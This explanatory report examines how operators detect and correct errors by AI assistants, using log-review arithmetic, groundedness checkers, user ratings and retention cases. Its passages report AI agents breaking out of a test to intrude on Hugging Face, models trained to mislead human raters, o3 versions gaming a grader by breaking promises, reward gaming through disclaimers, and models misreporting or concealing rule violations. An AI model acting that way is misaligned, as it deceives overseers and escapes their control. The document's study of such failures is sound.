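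The alert on 27 June came quickly, only a day after the activity behind it began. But OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communications at the time, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping the test in June might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents later found a different way out. Still, a company can read a log within a day and get very little from it if the reader doesn't recognize the problem or the right people don't hear about it.

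Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which was at most about four days after it began. The company's software used a language model to sort through security alerts, and AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, possibly because the intrusion had run over a weekend.

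On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI didn't yet know that its own models were responsible. A new alert on 19 July led it to investigate, and on 20 July the two companies found that some of the same stolen credentials appeared in both their investigations.

| Who found out | When it happened | When they learned of it | Delay | What prompted it |
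|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 13–15 July | Two to four days | Its own monitoring |
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 20 July | Nine days | Its own alert, then Hugging Face's evidence |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | Up to three or four months | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Six to eight months | Gathering transcripts for METR |

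The delays in the table run from the start of each break-in. Hugging Face had the best reason to look, because the intruders were in its own systems, and it also had a security team. A passenger who is given a wrong refund deadline has a reason to look too, but no security team. Anthropic and OpenAI had the logs of what their models had done, yet both learned the full story only after something happened outside the company. Both companies study AI misbehavior, so a train company that sees its assistant as a way to answer calls cheaply may well take longer.

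### From a review rate to a delay

We can estimate how long an error will last from how many logs a company reads and how good its reviewers are. Suppose the company reviews a randomly chosen share *s* of conversations, and a reviewer who reads an error recognizes it with probability *d*. The company then catches any one error with probability *s* × *d*.

Now suppose the assistant keeps making the same mistake because its knowledge base contains the old refund rule. Let *p* = *s* × *d* be the chance that the company catches any one wrong answer, and let *N* be the average number of wrong answers up to and including the first one caught. The first wrong answer adds one to the count. With probability 1 − *p* the company misses it, and there will be *N* more on average. So *N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*, or 1/(*s* × *d*).

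With *s* = 2% and *d* = 50%, the company has a 1% chance of catching a single error, and a repeated fault occurs 100 times on average before anyone catches it. At ten wrong answers a day, that takes ten days.

| Share reviewed | Errors recognized | Chance of catching one error | Average wrong answers up to the first catch | Days at ten a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 200 | 20 |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 100 | 10 |
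| 2% | 90% | 1.8% | 56 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 40 | 4 |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 2 | 0.2 |

The last row shows why companies want software to do the reading, although the result depends on whether automated checks recognize half of the errors. Since *s* and *d* are multiplied, doubling either one brings the same benefit. Doubling *d* could be much cheaper than hiring twice as many reviewers to double *s*. For example, a company could show reviewers the ticket data and the current rule next to each conversation.

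The number of wrong answers before the company catches the fault can be far from the average. In half of all cases, the company would catch it within 69 wrong answers, but in about one case in 20 it would go uncaught through almost 300, which is a month at ten a day. Missed mistakes also lower the odds in the earlier example, in which employees who read 2% of calls had an 87% chance of coming across a mistake repeated in 100 calls. If they recognize only half of the mistakes they read, their chance of catching it falls to 63%.

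Any delay before someone reads the log adds to this. If reviewers work a week behind, the assistant gives another 70 wrong answers before they reach the conversation that reveals the fault, bringing the average to 170. None of these figures includes the time needed to correct the fault.

Rare faults last longest. If the assistant gets a discount for pensioners wrong and only one caller a week asks about it, the assistant takes almost two years to give 100 wrong answers. The company never learns about 99 in 100 one-off errors, however long it keeps reviewing.

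A company can do better than a random sample if it knows where errors do the most harm. Suppose the help line takes 1,000 calls a day, 200 of them about refunds, and the reviewers have time to read 20. If they sample from all calls, they read 2% of the refund calls on average. If they read only refund calls, they read 10% of them, and the average number of wrong refund answers up to the first catch falls from 100 to 20. Some Minnesota hospitals did something similar when they monitored all access to the records of celebrities and other public figures. But the help line's reviewers would then read no other calls, so an error about luggage or bicycles could continue indefinitely. Anthropic's first search had the same weakness, because it covered only the transcripts that looked relevant.

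The formula also assumes that each reading is an independent chance to recognize the error, which is too optimistic if reviewers share a blind spot. If they always recognize half of all kinds of faults and never recognize the other half, *d* still averages 50%, but the company catches the first half after about 50 wrong answers and never catches the rest. For example, if a train company's reviewers checked the assistant's answers against the same outdated page that the assistant used, they would miss the resulting errors no matter how many logs they read.

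### How complaints and clicks compare

Staff who read only 2% of the logs can catch an error much sooner than passengers who rarely open a chatbot's links, and about as soon as passengers who open them often. If the staff recognize half of the errors they read, they catch the first one after about 100 wrong answers. In the earlier calculation for a chatbot with links, the company received its first report from a passenger after about 2,700 wrong answers if 1% of passengers opened the link, as on Google, and after about 110 if 25% did, as in experiments.

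A company can use both reviewers and passengers. With the higher click rate, one or the other would catch the fault after about 52 wrong answers on average. With the lower one, adding passengers would reduce the average only from 100, with reviewers alone, to 96.

Passengers on the phone have no link to open, but they find out about the error when the company refuses their refund. Suppose that 20% of the callers who hear "28 days" later claim too late, and that one in ten of those complains (both figures are invented). Then 2% of wrong answers lead to a complaint, and the first complaint takes 50 wrong answers on average, half as many as with log review. But a passenger who believes the 28-day deadline may not claim for weeks, and at ten calls a day the assistant would mislead another 280 people in four weeks.

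Unlike a random sample, a complaint also tells the company where to look. After the nurse in Florida reported one case, the hospital found thousands more in logs it already had. After the former patient in Massachusetts reported one, the hospital there found more than a thousand others in the same way. This works only if the person who handles the complaint opens the log. An employee who gets a complaint about a refused refund might explain the rule again without asking why the passenger thought it was different.

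None of this is fast enough to help the passenger who calls on the 19th, because even the fastest discovery in the table of incidents took about two days.

### Finding out what reviewers miss

A company can calculate *s* by dividing the number of conversations its staff reviewed by the total. It can't calculate *d* this way, because nobody has a list of the errors that reviewers missed. A reviewer who reports no errors in a month may have read only good answers or may not have been paying attention.

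The most direct way to measure *d* is to plant errors. The train company could copy 100 real conversations in which the assistant gave the right deadline, change the deadline in each copy to a wrong one, leave the retrieved passage as it was, and mix the copies into the ordinary review queue over several months. If reviewers caught 50, *d* would be about 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% to 60%. With only 20 planted errors and ten caught, the interval would run from 27% to 73%, too wide to be much use. No passenger would hear a planted error, because the company would change only the copies, but it would have to remove those copies from its statistics afterwards.

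The company should plant different kinds of errors, because reviewers are unlikely to be equally good at catching all of them. To imitate a misreported source, it would change the answer and keep the passage. For a fabrication, it would also delete the passage, leaving nothing in the log to support the answer. For an omission, it would cut the sentence about the deadline from the answer, and the reviewer would have to notice that something was missing. The planted errors should also be as hard to spot as real ones. An obvious error, such as changing the deadline to 28 years, would make the test overstate how many real errors reviewers catch.

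Reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully. A lasting improvement across all their reading would be welcome, but a short, announced test would make *d* look higher than it normally is. In the experiment described earlier, the 20 doctors who edited AI-written replies to patients corrected only a third of the planted errors. With *d* at one third and a review rate of 2%, a repeated fault would occur 150 times on average by the time a reviewer first caught it.

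Past incidents can also serve as test cases. Anthropic ran newer monitoring systems on transcripts of the incidents it had found. One group of monitors, which reads the model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident but caught the others. Three or four cases are far too few to estimate *d*. These incidents had also already been found, so a monitor could do well on them and still miss the kind that nobody has noticed yet.

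The scan of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again, which is better evidence that it works than finding nothing would have been. But a scan that recognized only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic also designed the scan after seeing the incidents.

If planting errors is too much trouble, a company can have two people review the same conversations without seeing each other's results. Suppose the first finds 30 errors, the second finds 20, and 12 errors are on both lists. The first reviewer found 12 of the second's 20, or 60%, which is an estimate of the first reviewer's *d*. If 30 errors are 60% of the total, there were about 50 errors, and the two reviewers together missed about 12. This method relies on the reviewers missing errors independently. If neither knows that the refund rule changed in April, both will accept the assistant's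 outdated answer, and the estimate won't include that error.

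## What automated checks and user ratings can tell the operator

Software can examine every output, including those with one-off errors that employees who read 2% of calls will almost always miss. The usual method is a groundedness check, which tests whether the source material supports each claim in an output. Its usefulness depends on how many errors it finds and how many good answers it flags by mistake.

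### From an answer to a flag

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, ran such a check on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat. They asked the assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on subjects such as health and the war in Ukraine. The check had three steps:

1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, split each answer into short factual statements and rewrote them so that each made sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with a name. It set aside opinions, questions and similar text.
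2. Search software cut the pages cited in the answer into passages of 500 characters and picked the five that best matched each statement.
3. The same language model read the five passages and labeled the statement supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

The groundedness score is the share of statements with the label "supported". It ranged from 74% for Qwen Chat to 86% for Perplexity.

The operator also has to set a threshold, such as flagging any answer with a statement that the checker rates as less than 50% likely to have support. It then has to decide whether to send flagged answers to a stricter check, send them to an employee, or withhold them. A stricter threshold finds more errors but also flags more good answers. Stricter instructions can have the same effect. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal citations. The models found more of the wrong citations when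 their instructions directed them to the cited page, but their false alarm rates rose by 1 to 25 percentage points.

If the train assistant invents "28 days" without retrieving anything, the check should flag the answer, because no passage supports it. It is harder to detect the error when the assistant applies the limit for disrupted trains to every refund, because the passage does contain "28 days", and a cut after 500 characters may have separated that sentence from the heading above it.

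Vykopal and colleagues did not have people check the labels, so their scores may be too high or too low. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on court decisions, and the model recognized only 45% of the claims that were missing from the source. If it did as badly with the chat assistants, the assistants' scores are too high. But five short passages can also miss support elsewhere on a long page, which would make the scores too low.

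### Errors that pass the check

A groundedness check can catch fabrications and misreported sources, but not the other two kinds of error in the train example, the wrong source and the omission.

When the assistant applies the old refund rule, its answer matches the page it used. Vykopal and colleagues found a similar problem with unreliable websites. Qwen Chat seldom cited one, but when it did, about 60% of the factual statements in the answer relied on such sites. An ordinary groundedness check would accept all of those statements. Vykopal and colleagues noticed them only because they had also looked up each site's reliability rating. A train company could similarly compare the date of purchase with the dates when a rule applies.

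Software that checks the statements in an answer cannot detect what the answer leaves out unless it also has a list of what a complete answer contains, like the model answers that ISD's researchers wrote for their election questions. The operator could write such lists for the 50 most common questions about tickets but not for everything a passenger might ask.

The check can also flag correct answers, such as a deadline the assistant gives from its training data without looking up the rule.

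### What the best checkers catch

Developers compare checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have labeled whether a document supports a claim. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 79.5% on all 29,320 test claims, the highest published average in mid-November 2026, though statistically tied with the next system. Hobbs and Hinson's company, Genstrata, makes the checker, which gives each claim to two fast models. Unless both confidently accept the claim, a slower model also checks it. Evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree.

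Balanced accuracy hides what kind of mistakes a checker makes, so the table gives both rates where possible.

| Test | Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact, 29,320 claims | Each of Hobbs and Hinson's two fast models, alone | About 67% | About 11% |
| LLM-AggreFact, 495 claims | Jev, a cheap model that returns only a decision | 77% | 18% |
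| LLM-AggreFact, 495 claims | GPT-6 Astra | 86% | 27% |
| *When Citations Mislead?*, court decisions | Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% | At most 11% |

The rows for Jev and GPT-6 Astra come from *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), by Do Rosario and Atef, who work for the chatbot company CustomGPT.ai. The paper reports how many unsupported claims each model let through, and its other counts imply the false alarm rates. The two models had almost the same balanced accuracy by the usual method, but Jev let through 23% of the unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra let through 14%.

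Gemini's result suggests that a checker can do much better on one narrow kind of document, so a train company would have to test the checker on the company's own answers. Some of the flags counted as false alarms on LLM-AggreFact may also be correct. More than half of its claims come from the RAGTruth dataset, and *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's human annotators missed many unsupported passages.

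A company that tests its checker with planted errors may overestimate how well it finds real ones if the planted errors are too easy to spot. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on several datasets and measured its F1, a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are real (1 is perfect). The detector scored 0.996 on errors that a model had produced on request but only about 0.67 on errors that models had made unprompted. The errors made on request were much easier to find because they looked visibly different from ordinary answers. All the detectors in the study also did worse when the source was longer than 5,000 characters, a length that a guide to refund rules can easily reach.

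### A million answers a day

Even a good checker produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator's assistant gives a million answers a day and 0.1% of them contain a fabrication. The checker catches 80% of these (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of the good answers, a rate that favors the checker compared with the table above.

| | Fabricated | Good | Total |
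|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 19,980 | 20,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 979,020 | 979,220 |
| All answers | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

**Only 800 of the 20,780 flags, about 4%, correctly mark a fabricated answer.** If a share *b* of answers is fabricated, and the check catches a share *r* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of good answers, then the share of flags that are correct is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). For half of the flags to be correct in this example, *f* would have to fall from 2% to about 0.08%.

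A check that wrongly flags 2% of correct statements will flag about 10% of answers made up of five correct statements.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, measured how well detectors work when errors are rarer. Their best detector had an F1 of 0.82 on 2,700 answers, 35% of which contained something unsupported. Its F1 fell to between 0.56 and 0.58 on answers from two models that made such errors only about 10% of the time. Part of the drop may have occurred because the detector was also somewhat worse at telling those models' good and bad answers apart. But errors in the example above are a hundred times rarer than in those models' answers.

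The flags are still useful. The 20,780 flagged answers contain 800 fabrications, while the same number of random answers would contain about 21. But reading every flagged answer, at five minutes each, would take more than 1,700 hours a day, the work of over 200 employees.

A second check on the flagged answers can reduce this. If it has the same recall and false alarm rate as the first, and its mistakes are independent, it keeps 640 of the 800 correct flags and about 400 of the 19,980 false ones. That leaves 1,040 answers for people to read, of which 62% are fabricated, and 11 employees can read them all. However, the company misses 360 fabrications a day instead of 200, because the second check removes some correct flags and can't recover anything the first one missed.

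The assumption that the two checks err independently is optimistic. The counts from Do Rosario and Atef imply that Jev and GPT-6 Astra both misjudged 66 of the 495 claims, roughly three times as many as if their mistakes were unrelated, though the human labels may be wrong for some of these. If the second check repeated 20% of the first one's false alarms instead of 2%, only about 14% of the remaining flags would mark real errors.

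Cost is a good reason to check answers in two stages. At Do Rosario and Atef's prices, checking one claim in each of a million answers costs about $48 with Jev and $8,930 with GPT-6 Astra. Running Jev on every answer and Astra only on 20,780 flagged answers would cost about $230. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts also used two stages.

Some checks are fast enough to run before the user gets the answer. The models in Rathmayr's study took 0.06 to 0.2 seconds per answer, which a caller would hardly notice. The train company could transfer a flagged call to an employee instead of reading out "28 days", which would help the passenger who rings on the 19th. But by the figures above, about 25 of every 26 transferred callers would have received a good answer from the assistant anyway.

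### What people still have to read

Employees have to read the flags that remain and take them seriously. In the example with a million answers a day and a single check, an employee who dismissed every flag without looking would be right 96% of the time. Hobbs and Hinson warn that false flags teach people to ignore a checker. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem at the company. Automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

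People also have to find out what the software misses. Planting errors is a much quicker way to do this than reading unflagged answers at random, because after two checks only about one unflagged answer in 2,800 contains a fabrication.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend that people searching logs for rare, dangerous actions prioritize missing as few as possible, because they can check the few hits by hand. This makes sense for their example, an agent that deletes a database, because few other logs resemble it. It works less well for a wrong refund deadline, because an answer with the wrong date looks like one with the correct date.

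Anthropic found that a model's mistaken reasoning can mislead an automated monitor that reads it. A groundedness check can avoid this problem by giving the checker only the answer and the source.

### Why ratings reward plausible answers

Many operators also ask users to rate answers, for example with a thumbs up or down. Ratings are cheap to collect, and a company can learn from them that an assistant is slow, rude or hard to understand. Ratings are much less useful for finding false answers, because people who can't see the source can only judge how true an answer seems.

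Suppose a train company compares two versions of its assistant (the figures here are again invented). Both answer 90% of questions correctly. For the other 10%, the first version admits that it couldn't find the rule, and the second makes one up. Callers approve of 80% of confident answers, whether true or false, and 30% of admissions. The first version gets 75% approval and the second 80%, so a company that goes by ratings will choose the version that invents rules. Callers who lose refunds because of an invented rule have usually rated the answer long before they find out.

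Developers can build the same preference into a model through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. If raters can't tell a plausible falsehood from the truth, training on their ratings won't favor the truth.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models that are now very old. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. For 250 questions in each task, evaluators judged outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five people judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and ten programming students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

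Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more correct. The evaluators also became worse at rejecting wrong ones:

| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted ratings of arguments about passages | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted ratings from a public chatbot comparison site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
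| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the few tests that evaluators usually tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models improved and misled people far less often. So the flawed reward, rather than training in general, seems to have caused the problem.

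The evaluators had the passage, but only three minutes to read about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words). The experiment therefore doesn't show how often people without any source would approve wrong answers. But the ratings behind the first row came from the 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues, in which the judges couldn't read the passage, so the reward for that row came from people in nearly the same position as a caller to the help line.

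### When the model learns what the grader wants

Replacing user ratings with an automated grader that can see the source removes one weakness, but a model can also learn to please the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's 2025 model o3. The versions came from different stages of one training run that did not include safety training.

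A model optimizing for its grader's approval and one following its developer's intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

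| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later versions also tended to side more with the grader in 14 coding tests with conflicts over harmless matters, such as single or double quotation marks. Released models go through safety training that these versions lacked, and the documents may have influenced the models in ways that Højmark and colleagues didn't intend. The result shows what this kind of training can do, but not how often a help line's assistant behaves this way.

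The train company would run a risk if it used its groundedness check both to find errors and to train or select the assistant. A high score could then mean that the assistant had learned to follow the rules, or only that it had learned to write whatever the check accepts. For example, it might pass the check easily by copying a sentence from the source that doesn't answer the question. Anthropic describes a real case from early 2026 in which a model in training kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. The train company could keep a second check that has no influence on training and see whether the two still agree.

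### Models that report their own errors

An operator could ask the model to report on its own work, since it may have information that a checker lacks. But training that rewards only good-looking answers does little to encourage a model to admit faults. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to address this in 2025 by training models to write a separate confession after the main answer. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault did not lower the score for the task. *Split Personality Training* reports that the confessions missed little of the models' misbehavior. It also notes that confession training changes the same model that does the ordinary work and could make it worse at that work.

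Later tests of ordinary reports, without special confession training, found that models leave out a lot. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 44 versions of AI models on tasks where the tests conflicted with the instructions, so an agent could pass by cheating. About 51% of final reports mentioned the conflict when the agent had cheated, compared with about 83% when it hadn't. Reports that mentioned the faulty test did not necessarily admit to exploiting it. Newer versions mentioned the conflict more often, at least when they didn't cheat. Claude Opus 5 mentioned it in all 60 of its reports from those cases.

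Models differ widely in how often they disclose that they broke a rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) classified the reports that 12 models wrote after breaking one. The six models with the most violations disclosed between 1 and 9 of the 19 or 20 violations examined for each, while the other six disclosed most of theirs. In 12 of 20 cases, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had followed the rules, as did Muse Glimmer 30B in 12 of 19. Other reports described the action without calling it a violation, and an attentive employee might still recognize it as one.

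A model that reports its own error can also understate how serious it is. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a separate AI judge rated 478 cases of self-reported misbehavior as medium or high severity, but the models had rated 474 of them as low. The models were reasonably good at naming the type of misbehavior, so an operator could use such reports to sort errors by kind. But if its staff read only the reports that the models marked as serious, they would miss nearly all the serious errors.

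Asking a model how it usually behaves is even less reliable. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they correct their mistakes, and they chose "explicit admission" in 96.4% of their answers. In their actual behavior, explicit admissions appeared only 22.9% of the time.

Models also sometimes confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned models about bad behaviors they hadn't been trained to show. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly admitted to inventing citations in 8 of 40 questions, and two Qwen models did so in 1 of 40. Even the lower rate, 2.5%, would be a problem at scale. If a model fabricated something in about 1 of every 1,000 answers, confessed to half of those fabrications, and falsely confessed after 2.5% of good answers, a million answers a day would produce about 25,000 confessions, of which only 2% would be real.

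Most of these studies concern cheating and broken rules, where the model's own log shows what it did. An honest mistake is harder to report. If the train assistant took "28 days" from an outdated page, it could truthfully report that it had looked up the refund rule and followed it.

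## Whether operators keep the record, correct the error and tell those affected

A company can learn of an error from its software, a complaint or the model's report, and still do nothing about it. The train company can help the passengers who heard "28 days" only if it kept a record of their calls. It must then correct the outdated page and tell those passengers that they were misinformed.

### Police reports without a first draft

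Axon, which sells body cameras and software to police forces, makes Draft One, which drafts police reports. It uses a variant of ChatGPT that receives the audio from an officer's camera, but not the video, and writes a draft based on what people said. The draft has bracketed placeholders where the officer can add observations. The officer is supposed to correct the text, then signs a statement that they have reviewed it and copies the text into the report. The draft disappears when the officer closes the window.

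Draft One, Axon's software for drafting police reports from audio, saves neither the first draft nor any later version, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group that reviewed Axon's manuals and police department records. If the police keep the recording, a defense lawyer can still find an error by comparing it with the final report, but nobody can establish whether the software or the officer introduced the error. If a report states that someone made a threatening gesture, the officer may have seen the gesture and added it, or the model may have inferred it from the audio. An officer accused of lying could also blame the software.

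A police department that doesn't keep the AI's drafts can't count how many errors its officers correct. Researchers don't have this count for AI scribes either, but at UC Davis the vendor could supply editing data for some of the notes.

Axon's product manager for generative AI said at a public discussion that the company chose this design to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors, who might have to hand stored drafts to the defense. A colleague added that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every version. In Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, an Axon spokesperson said that Draft One follows the usual police process, in which only the approved report is saved. The comparison with ordinary report writing is reasonable for an officer's own unfinished sentences but weaker for the first draft,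 because software wrote that draft and the police need it to find out how often the software is wrong.

Axon promotes its audit log as the main safeguard, according to EFF. The log records that an officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the draft contained. Some departments couldn't list the reports written with the software's help. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for them. The Palm Beach County sheriff's office found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "Draft One". When the police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find theirs, Axon exported the data from its internal records.

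California has since required police to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as the final report. Senate Bill 524, which the governor signed in October 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, also requires agencies to disclose the use of AI in a report and record who used the software and which footage it drew on. Before the legislature passed the bill, EFF wrote that Draft One, as designed, could not comply with it.

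The law doesn't make the drafts public. California exempts police narrative reports from disclosure, as EFF notes in its guide to requesting such records. A defendant may be able to get a draft through the court, but a researcher who wants to compare a thousand drafts with their final versions will probably need the police to cooperate.

### When deletion protects people

Companies also have good reasons to delete records. Under a zero data retention agreement, an AI developer processes a customer's requests but doesn't keep them or the model's replies afterwards, usually with some exceptions. A hospital or bank may insist on this so that thieves can't steal the conversations from the developer and courts can't order it to release them.

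An operator with a zero data retention agreement can still keep its own log. If the train company had such an agreement with OpenAI, it could store each call and the passage its assistant retrieved, but it would then hold the only copy. If it deleted that copy too, nobody could check the answers, much as with the doctors' visits, where hospitals delete the audio within days.

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. The system could resolve much of the conflict between privacy and safety for recognizably dangerous requests, such as help with a cyberattack. It is less promising for the errors discussed here, because a misuse monitor is unlikely to flag a polite answer that gives the wrong refund deadline.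 And if conversations aren't kept, a company that later learns about a new kind of error can't search past conversations for it.

Anthropic relied on saved transcripts for its September assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, in which it withdrew its earlier explanation of the models' behavior. It restarted models from chosen points in the transcripts, changed the evidence given to them and checked whether they acted differently. It could not have run these tests with only a monitor's verdict from the day of the incident.

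Saved transcripts mattered even more in a case from Anthropic's August risk report. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that for 11 months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the model. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to reviewers. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it was able to use Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message people had sent. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of those, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises that deliberately tested the model. Under zero retention, Anthropic would have known that the filters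 were off but not what people had asked.

A train company needs only the answer, the retrieved passage and the date of purchase to find and correct a wrong deadline, so it could remove the passenger's name from the record. But then it couldn't tell the passenger about the error. To do that, it would need to keep a way of connecting the call to the customer for at least as long as a refund dispute is likely to last, perhaps in a separate file that few employees can open.

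### What Air Canada did with a known error

Moffatt v. Air Canada also documents how an operator responded to an error. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could apply for a bereavement fare after traveling and linked to a page that ruled this out.

Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, booked two flights for a total of about $1,640 and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November, then learned from employees that the airline didn't grant it retroactively. The emails continued, and on 8 February, 83 days after the application and three days after Moffatt sent the screenshot, a representative admitted the error and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada controlled both the chatbot and the correct page throughout, but the published decision contains no sign that the airline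 noticed the contradiction before Moffatt did or looked for other customers who had received the same answer.

Admitting the error didn't lead Air Canada to pay for it. It offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept, and then defended itself before the Civil Resolution Tribunal with three arguments:

- **It wasn't liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot.** Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on that website.
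- **Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page.** Rivers replied that Moffatt had no reason to know which part of the website was accurate.
- **The airline's contract terms protected it.** Air Canada didn't submit the terms, so Rivers rejected this defense for lack of proof.

In February 2024, a year after the airline's admission, Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation. To win such a claim, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

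Operators have a reason to keep records, because a company that can't produce its log might lose a dispute as Air Canada did. The airline denied Moffatt's claims but provided no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers drew an adverse inference, meaning that he assumed the missing evidence wouldn't have helped the airline, and accepted the figure of about $380 per flight that Moffatt had heard on the phone. But a tribunal draws this inference only when the company hasn't sufficiently explained the gap, and a routine deletion policy might be a sufficient explanation. Moffatt also had a screenshot, which a caller to a phone line would not have.

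The decision has limited reach. The tribunal handles small claims of up to $5,000, according to the law firm Lerners, and Business Law Today notes that it is not a court. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all, but Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on that, since he treated the chatbot like any other page of the website.

### Why liability is a weak reason to look

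Companies pay mainly the people who notice a wrong answer, complain and persist. They would have a strong reason to look for wrong answers if they had to pay for every one.

The help line in the earlier calculations takes 1,000 calls a day and gives ten callers the wrong deadline. If 20% of them claim too late, two passengers a day lose a refund. At £100 each (again an invented figure), passengers lose £200 a day. If one in ten complains and gets the money back, the company pays an average of £20 a day. Reading 2% of the calls, at five minutes each, takes an hour and 40 minutes, or about £33 a day if an employee costs £20 an hour. The review would be worth its cost to the passengers, but not to a company that considers only the compensation it pays.

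Telling those affected makes the difference larger. If the error lasts 100 days, 200 passengers lose a total of £20,000, and the 20 who complain receive £2,000. A company that then checks its logs and writes to the other 180 must pay another £18,000. Liability gives the company a good reason to correct the outdated page, because each further complaint costs money, but also a reason not to review old calls.

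This calculation leaves out several reasons to look for errors. Employees who read calls also find other faults, and a newspaper story could cost the company far more than the refunds. Where a single error can do great harm, such as a wrong dose in a medical note, one successful claim could cost as much as years of review. A regulator can also penalize a company for not looking. Memorial Healthcare System paid $5.5 million partly for not reviewing its access logs.

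### The Post Office and Horizon

The best-documented case in which only the operator oversaw a system predates language models. The British Post Office began introducing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, supplied and ran it. Most branch managers were self-employed subpostmasters. If a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office usually demanded the difference from the manager, and it prosecuted many managers for theft, fraud or false accounting.

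Much of what we know comes from the Horizon Issues judgment, which Mr Justice Fraser issued in December 2019 in *Bates v Post Office*, and from the public inquiry under Wyn Williams, who published the first volume of his report in July 2025.

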